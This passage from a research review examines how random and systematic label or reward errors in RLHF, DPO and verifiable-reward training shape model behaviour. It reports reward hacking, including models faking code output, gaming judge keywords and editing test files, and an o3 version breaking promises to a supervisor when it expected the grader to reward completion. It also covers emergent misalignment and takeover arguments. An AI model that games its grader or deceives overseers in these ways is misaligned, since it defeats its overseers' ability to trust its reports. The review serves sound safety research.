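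### Stress as a possible shared bias

Working conditions could create such a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that psychological strain leads raters to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, but they have no data yet. Evidence of this strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who rank AI responses.

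Their calculation shows how a small effect could matter. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, which gives comforting responses a score advantage of 0.12. If all comforting responses had this advantage, strong optimization (k = 10) would raise their share from 20% to 45% under the reweighting formula used earlier for sycophancy.

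If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing material, though only companies with detailed labeling records can check this. In trained models, the effect should be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to absent on neutral questions. A model that is equally warm on every topic would count against the hypothesis. But finding the predicted pattern in a model's answers wouldn't establish the cause, because a company may have trained the model to be comforting on purpose.

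Labels from the same people under different conditions would be better evidence. The BA-DPO theorem implies that if a developer treated each person's rested and strained sessions as two separate raters, the labels could show how much the bias changed between sessions. The labels still wouldn't show any bias present in both.

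## Does reinforcement learning treat random and systematic reward errors differently?

Nobody knows which labels are wrong in most preference data, which limits what experiments on it can show. Mathematics and programming largely avoid this problem because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a policy generates several responses to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the code against tests. Researchers can start with a reliable checker, add errors of a chosen kind, and track both the reward the policy receives and the reward it would have received without the errors.

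Checker errors differ somewhat from flipped preferences. A checker judges one response at a time, so it can either reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). A flipped preference does both at once by favoring the worse response over the better one. In RLVR, errors also reach the policy directly, without a reward model in between. The checker scores responses the policy has just written, so its error rate can change as the policy learns, whereas the flip rate of a preference dataset stays fixed.

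Work on RLVR calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on anything else, such as a keyword in the response. Systematic errors correspond to structured flips in preference data.

### Why random errors mainly slow learning

The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a group of responses to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes responses with a positive result more likely.

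On average, a correct response earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong response earns the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct responses become more common whenever J is above zero and less common whenever it is below zero. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink preferences.

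Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct response then gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, for an overall average of 0.34. A correct response scores 0.56 above that average, compared with 0.8 under a perfect checker, so the errors shrink the gap by a factor of 0.7, which is J. They also raise the standard deviation of the reward from 0.40 to 0.47. When the gap is divided by the standard deviation, the policy learns about 59% as fast as it would with a perfect checker.

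To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
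| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The standard deviation can explain why the two checkers with a J of 0.3 gave different results. At the model's starting accuracy, it is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the formula predicts that learning starts out 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives.

The theory also predicts that any J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, so random errors affect how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test this. The prediction assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where reward and penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point toward the starting model. Random errors then lower final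 accuracy, however long training lasts.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, adding one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. The table shows how often the trained models solved new sums on the first attempt.

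| Checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
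| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

(Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.)

Random errors slowed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points short when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

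Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO then had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. The same happened when the trigger for a reward was "Certainly", which the models put in front of mostly correct reasoning. When the trigger was "python", they began writing code and making up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

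The error did less damage when the checker rewarded the trigger only some of the time. When it rewarded "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen got worse at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The plateaus also became milder as the probability fell.

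The formula for J helps explain this. If a checker always accepts responses that contain "python", its false-positive rate among those responses is 100%, so J is zero and a correct answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. If the false-positive rate is 80%, J is 0.2, and at 50% it is 0.5, so correct answers still get more reward on average. As with flipped preferences, the error rate among the affected responses matters more than the overall rate.

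### Why the starting error rate misleads

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases to find out which triggers cause a collapse. For each phrase, they measured how often the model used it before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that were common and associated with worse answers led to collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model reached 89% accuracy without learning to use it. Phrases associated with better answers, such as "to the result", usually produced a plateau.

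A lower error rate can even do more harm. A checker that accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, made fewer errors than one that accepted both, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models toward consistently over- or underestimating. Directional flips are similar because they also don't cancel out.

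The policy can also raise the error rate. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose the checker at first accepts 30% of responses, a third of them wrong, and later accepts 60%, five sixths of them wrong. The reward has doubled, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 20% to 10%. In their analysis, accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of all accepted responses, so as that share grows, it can grow faster.

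The error also does harm only if the policy can produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the error did not harm it. The collapse doesn't seem to be limited to small models, since OLMo3-32B showed the same three patterns.

### Are noisy rewards tolerable or destructive?

Two papers seem to contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a model learning to write short Python programs lost little from moderate noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that noise lowered mathematics performance by 8 to 10 percentage points. *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), also describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which mathematics training still worked when a large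 share of the rewards were reversed.

| Study | Errors | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards reversed for 20% of groups | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards reversed for 30% of groups | About 2 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 3.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of answer key wrong | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% of answer key wrong | 9.8 points |
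| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

The results hardly conflict at low error rates. A loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate is well within the 95% interval for Python programs at 20% noise, which runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. "Destructive" mainly describes training in which most or all of the answers are wrong.

The type of error also differs. Each time the policy saw a problem, Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to reverse every reward in the group of responses. A reversal exactly reverses the learning signal, so at a 20% reversal rate the average signal is still 0.6 of the original. When they instead reversed the rewards of individual responses at a 10% rate, the final score fell from 0.884 to 0.863, while group reversals at the same rate left it at 0.883. This comparison is based on only a few runs.

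When a question's answer key is wrong, the checker always rejects correct responses and accepts responses that match the wrong answer, so J is at or below zero for that question however clean the rest of the data is. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes. The policy already tended to give these answers, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data. Using random numbers as answer keys reduced accuracy even more, to below that of the untrained model. Exploitation can't easily explain this, since a policy can hardly learn to predict random numbers.

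Training budget and settings explain other differences. If random errors slow learning, performance will be lower when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting, and omitted the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

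The choice of baseline matters too. Lv and colleagues' model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% despite the reversed rewards, keeping about 95% of the gain from clean training. But an untrained model may fail partly because it doesn't put its answer in the format the checker requires. Zhu and Kang therefore also compared against training that rewarded only correct formatting, and training on entirely wrong answers did no better. When they gave the models several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

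Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model even though they carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Qwen's training data may have included the test problems, since the model could reconstruct over half of them from the first 60% of each problem. Other researchers attribute the gain to how GRPO limits its updates or to the strength of the starting model.

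### When an error does lasting harm

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics. When 10% of rewards were flipped at random, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from clean training. When the checker tested only the format of the answer, the figures were 30% and 16%. Because this checker rewarded only format, the policy learned to produce the right format 97% of the time.

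Systematic reward errors do little damage if the policy doesn't learn to produce the wrongly rewarded outputs more often. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models against tests known to accept some wrong programs, and against a much larger set of tests. In the main experiment, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems was only 0.2 points lower. The weaker tests accepted the same faulty programs every time, but the share of rewarded responses that were faulty didn't grow during training. Each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so no single trick worked everywhere. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and larger models or longer runs might find more of these gaps.

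AI judges are easier to exploit because one phrase can work on any prompt. In one case Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. However, most of the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. In their synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

### How far this applies to rewards learned from preferences

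Gupta and Joshi's review mostly did not cover learned preference models, but experiments with AI judges test a similar case. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added one bias at a time to a judge that scores responses against a list of criteria. The policy learned to exploit biases toward certain words and toward self-praise on both datasets. It never exploited a bias toward a certain tone on one dataset or a bias toward a certain format on the other. On health questions, the self-praise bias lowered the policy's score from 47.4 to 36.1.

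Random flips in preference labels can become systematic errors in the reward. Unlike a checker with random errors, a reward model repeats the same mistakes once its training ends. If a few random flips make it overrate an unusual phrase, it will overrate that phrase every time the policy writes it.

Structured flips also differ in how much a policy can exploit them. A policy can make almost any response longer or more flattering, so it can exploit a bias toward length or agreement on nearly every prompt. If raters instead reversed every label on medical questions, the policy would learn to give worse medical answers. But it can't choose its prompts, so it couldn't earn the mistaken reward on other questions by changing the subject. If the flips fall on close calls and favor no particular feature, the policy has no consistent pattern to reproduce.

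Correcting a reward model's known biases may not stop a policy from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a preference reward model on examples of the behaviors that a policy had exploited, then trained a policy against the new version. Scores on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones.

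Standard DPO gives the policy less opportunity to exploit reward errors, because it trains the policy on a fixed set of responses and never scores new ones. The policy can still learn any bias in the labels, as the experiment with planted names showed, but it can't discover new behaviors that earn reward through trial and error.

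## Can structured flips give a model values nobody intended?

Suppose raters reverse every label on medical questions and no others. A reward model that then scores bad medical advice above good has learned the raters' error as a rule. If it also scores bad advice about pensions and home repairs above good, it has learned an unintended value, which here means a preference that extends to domains where no labels were flipped. A "value" is a consistent pattern in a reward model's scores or a policy's behavior, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings or beliefs.

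A bonus for long answers doesn't meet this definition if raters made the same mistake on every topic, and neither does sycophancy. Researchers have worried mainly about general preferences for whatever the rater or grader will approve and for harmful responses.

### Why errors might reward predicting the rater

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make predictable errors. The function that best explains their ratings therefore describes how they answer, including their mistakes, rather than what they want. An AI system that learned this function perfectly and maximized it would seek out situations in which people mistakenly give high ratings.

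The argument works only for structured flips, because no model can predict random ones on new pairs. If the errors follow a rule, as in the earlier example of outdated tax facts, a model that predicts the raters' choices matches more labels than one that serves the intended goal, so training favors predicting the raters.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine training an AI system to answer questions about what it knows, with people judging the answers. The system could learn to report what it knows, or it could become what they call a human simulator, which works out what a person looking at the same evidence would say. Both kinds of system get full marks on questions that people judge correctly, but the human simulator scores higher on questions where people are mistaken.

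Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), applied similar reasoning to a powerful model trained with human feedback on many kinds of tasks, such as software development and novel-writing. Wherever raters reward the wrong thing, a model that works out how to score well gets higher ratings than one that is just honest. Cotra concludes that training a model this way would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures.

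*AGI Ruin* also contains an objection to this argument. Yudkowsky writes that training a model on a loss function doesn't make it pursue that function in new situations, just as natural selection favored reproductive fitness without making people explicitly pursue it. By the same logic, training on a rater's labels needn't make a model seek the rater's approval. For instance, a reward model can reproduce a bias toward length by adding points for each extra sentence, without representing the rater.

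*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue about Yudkowsky's argument, raises other doubts. One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when the obvious harm is some lost value where it is wrong. Human feedback also rewards responses that are actually good, so a model may learn some of the intended motive along with the unintended one. The other participant agrees that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, but thinks human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. For example, people misjudge what will make them happy and misremember what made them happy in the past. This participant expects strong optimization to align a model with the rating process itself, but this is a forecast, not an experimental result.

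### A test for reward-seeking

A model that serves users and a model that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what models believe about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

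Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the effect of the belief grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The effect also grew in a different test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

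The growth also appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other three, the results changed little during training.

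The method may be biased toward finding that models favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a known party, and on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly found that the model trained to please the user slightly favored the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. A constant bias could inflate the measured effect at any one point but wouldn't explain why the effect grew.

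This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts its grader will reward. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns errors in human labels. Predicting what the grader rewards may help a model score well even if the grader never errs, and the experiment didn't vary the grader's errors.

The same work also examined two models trained with an exploitable grading error. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, switching the grader's supposed preference shifted the coding style of the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. Training against a faulty grader therefore came with a stronger general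 tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences. Some of the increase may come from the training itself, because the comparison didn't include models trained equally long against a sound grader.

### A thousand reversed labels

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) looked for the same effect in reward models trained on flipped preference labels, a more direct test of whether such training creates a general preference for harm.

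They began with two public reward models of about 8 billion parameters, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, either medical or financial. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, and every label favored the harmful response. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a feverish two-year-old has had a first seizure. The sound response says a medical professional must see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

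Several precautions kept the models from learning something other than harm. The two responses in a pair were similar in length and in how much they hedged. The users' questions stated no belief or plan, so the harmful response couldn't win by agreeing with the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so a reward model couldn't do well on the test by recognizing one generator's style.

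As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favored the politer one. The Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher before fine-tuning, and the table shows how often it did afterward.

| Domain of the test pairs | Medical flips | Financial flips | Politeness control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99% | 97% | 22% |
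| Financial | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Home safety | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Legal | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Career | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 6% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| All pairs | 87.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| The seven domains not used in training | 86.0% | 97.3% | 7.7% |

Puri and Prakash give two totals for the financial flips, 97.6% in one table and 95.5% in others. The domain figures add up to 780 of the 799 pairs, which is 97.6%, so the lower total appears to be a mistake. The Qwen-based model gave similar results, at 91.5% after medical flips and 95.7% after financial ones.

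A reward model trained only on reversed medical labels almost always preferred harmful advice about law, sports and home safety. This preference is an unintended value by the definition above.

The control shows that narrow fine-tuning alone doesn't have this effect, although the control is imperfect. The politer responses were longer and less specific, and the harmful test responses tended to be more reassuring. When the researchers retrained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, the control preferred the harmful response on 19% of all pairs and 40% of medical ones. A preference for reassuring responses may therefore explain a small part of the inversion.

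The fine-tuned models kept most of their general ability. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after financial flips and 78.5% after medical ones. Both versions still beat the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9%.

On the benchmark's safety questions, the score fell from 96.3% to 89.8% and 85.3%. The models still usually preferred the safe response, so they hadn't learned to prefer harm of every kind. The comparison is inexact because RewardBench 2 involves picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two.

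### The same labels in DPO

Puri and Prakash also gave the same 1,000 pairs to the language models that the reward models were built from. They counted how often a model assigned the harmful response a higher probability per token than the sound one.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on harmful responses only | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical flips | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
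| Llama, financial flips | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical flips | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial flips | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

DPO barely changed Qwen's preferences but changed Llama's considerably. Even so, the DPO-trained models gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Models trained only on the harmful responses gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time.

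Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the measures they compare aren't equivalent. A reward model is trained to rank responses, whereas the probability a language model gives a text also depends on how ordinary its wording is. DPO trains probabilities relative to the starting model, so it can greatly raise the probability of the harmful response relative to the other response without making it the more probable of the two. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the DPO-trained models wrote no misaligned answers, which suggests that an inverted ranking doesn't always show up in what a model writes.

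### What changed inside the reward model

A reward model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Its last layer compares this vector with a scoring direction:

reward = length of the activation vector × length of the scoring direction × cosine of the angle between them

The reward is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. In the Llama-based model, the activation vectors are about 145 units long and the scoring direction about 1, and fine-tuning hardly changed either length. Nearly all the change in reward therefore came from the angles. The table shows the average angle for each kind of response.

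| Version of the model | Sound responses | Harmful responses | Average lead of the sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 points |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 points |
| Medical flips | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 points |
| Financial flips | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 points |

All three kinds of fine-tuning reduced the angle between a sound response and its harmful counterpart from 27.6° to about 4°. Puri and Prakash call this compression and regard it as a side effect of narrow fine-tuning, since the politeness labels produced it too. Only the harmful labels also rotated the harmful responses past the sound ones, and this rotation reversed the ranking.

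Compression came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, about 70% of the original difference in angle was gone, but the model still preferred the sound response on more than 90% of pairs. By then, the sound response's average lead had shrunk from 37 points to 8 or 9, so a rotation of a few degrees was enough to reverse it.

Puri and Prakash haven't shown that compression is necessary to invert a reward model, though it may make inversion easier. In the DPO-trained Llama, the angle between the two kinds of response grew from 19° to more than 50° while the model's preferences shifted toward harm. A decisive test would be to penalize compression during training and check whether the ranking still reverses.

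### What the experiment leaves out

Every label in the fine-tuning data was reversed. In the idealized theory, flips confined to medical prompts don't change preferences on other subjects, because correct labels on those subjects prevent it. This data had no labels for law, sports or relationships, so nothing in it kept the reversed preferences from spreading to them. A developer's dataset would normally contain many correct labels on those subjects.

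The experiment also had no arm with random flips, so it can't show that the structure of the flips caused the spread. A fairer comparison would use 10,000 pairs from all eight domains and flip 1,000 labels, all in medicine in one arm and at random in the other. Random flips at a 10% rate should weaken every preference without reversing any. It is unknown whether the effect of the medical flips would still spread to other domains.

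Puri and Prakash also don't provide a dose-response curve, since they used 1,000 pairs in every run except one, which used 1,500 and also trained for more steps. Most results come from a single run, both reward models come from the same developer, and AI models wrote all of the advice.

They also didn't train a policy against an inverted reward model, the test that matters most for the practical risk. They cite Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with an AI grader produced emergent misalignment in open language models after a short warm-up. This makes it plausible that an inverted reward model could harm a policy, but the grader in that work was a prompted language model, not a reward model trained on flipped labels.

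### A harmful trait or similar prompts?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that models already represent harmfulness as a general trait. Strengthening this trait may be an easier way to fit harmful medical examples than learning to be harmful only about medicine. Puri and Prakash cite two studies by Soligo and colleagues that support this. In the earlier study, models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed similar "misalignment directions" in their activations, and removing such a direction reduced the misalignment. In the later study, the researchers could train a model to be harmful in just one domain, but making it harmful in general achieved a lower loss for a weight change of the same size.

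Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data predicts the spread better. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training prompts in the original model's representations. The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further away. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

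That correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 before computing it and reported the layer that gave the strongest result for each model. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which could make harmful answers easier to give. For insecure code, distance was not linked to open-endedness but still predicted harm.

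Their other experiments don't depend on the correlation. Rewriting harmful medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The misalignment directions were also less universal than the earlier work suggested. In the model Olmo, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

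Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that fine-tuned models don't simply adopt an evil persona. When they told the original models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so the average doesn't show that an evil persona behaves in one consistent way.

The results for reward models fit the similarity explanation quite well. All of Puri and Prakash's domains involve ordinary people asking for advice, and the prompts came from the same procedure. On test pairs the researchers built for Betley's open-ended questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful response only 17% of the time after medical flips and 37% after financial ones. The rates were highest, at 69% and 90%, for the question closest to a request for advice, which was about a husband. They were 1% and 18% for a question about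 being ruler of the world.

Some domains may have been harder to reverse because the original model's preferences there were stronger. Relationships had the largest starting lead for sound advice, 44 points, and one of the weakest inversions. But strength of preference can't be the whole explanation, because the question asking for philosophical thoughts started with a lead of only 16 points, and the model preferred the harmful response on just 2% and 13% of those pairs. Measuring the distance between training and test prompts in these reward models would be a better check, but nobody has done it.

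Both explanations can be partly right. Similarity predicts where harmful behavior appears, but it doesn't explain why reversed labels about seizures favor bad legal advice instead of, say, any reply that plays down a risk. Some shared representation of harmful advice probably explains this. The evidence against a single harmful trait is stronger than the evidence against several narrower ones, such as one for giving bad advice and another for writing unsafe code.

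Pretraining offers some indirect evidence about broad traits. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate at which a model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9% on scenarios the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on other scenarios. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the covered scenarios and had no effect on the others. Only good behavior generalized beyond the covered scenarios, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that harmful traits spread especially easily.

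### When the effect stays in one place

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, come closer to a realistic dataset by flipping only the pairs that a classifier linked to hate speech. Flipping every targeted pair lowered a small reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. The attack steered language models toward undesirable behavior within the targeted topics. Average accuracy can't show whether the reward models also made more mistakes on other topics, so these results are only weak evidence that correct labels keep the damage within the targeted ones.

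Supervised fine-tuning provides a clearer case. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the trigger. They also describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues, in which adding harmless data hid misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples.

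Clean data can create a harmful effect as well as confine one, as it did in some experiments by Clarke and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks, each with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the model's own ordinary answers made up the rest, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt, the model trained on this mixture had a rate of 4.5%, about the same as before fine-tuning.

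In another experiment, wrong labels on some digits led a network to misread other digits that had never been mislabeled. The small network first learned to read handwritten digits. It then trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure was 60.5%. Without the patch, the network made this mistake on at most 0.3% of images.

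Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the mislabeled images, the patch always appears together with the digits 0 to 4, so the network can blame either for the label 7. Correct images of the same digits rule out the digits and leave the patch. For language models, the strength of the learned trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of harmful examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 harmful examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

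Experiments mostly support the role of similarity. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matched clean examples with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems lowered it to 6.0%. But the formula can't explain why a large enough set of harmful examples sometimes teaches the behavior without any clean data.

Preference datasets often have the structure this model describes. If raters reverse labels only on medical questions, the medical topic can act as the trigger, and correctly labeled pairs on other subjects supply the contrast. The reward model should then learn to prefer harmful medical advice without preferring harmful advice in general, a narrower result than Puri and Prakash found. But none of the experiments by Clarke and colleagues used preference pairs, and most used models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. Mixing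 the 1,000 reversed medical pairs with increasing numbers of correct pairs from the other seven domains would show whether reward models behave the same way.

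## Can each kind of flip be detected and corrected?

Random flips are the easiest to correct because the flip rate alone describes them completely. A developer who knows that rate can undo their average effect without identifying which labels are wrong. Structured flips require a separate estimate of the rate for each kind of pair, and the labels alone aren't always enough to make one.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

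Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted a correction from research on classifiers to DPO. With a known flip rate ε, the loss for each pair becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

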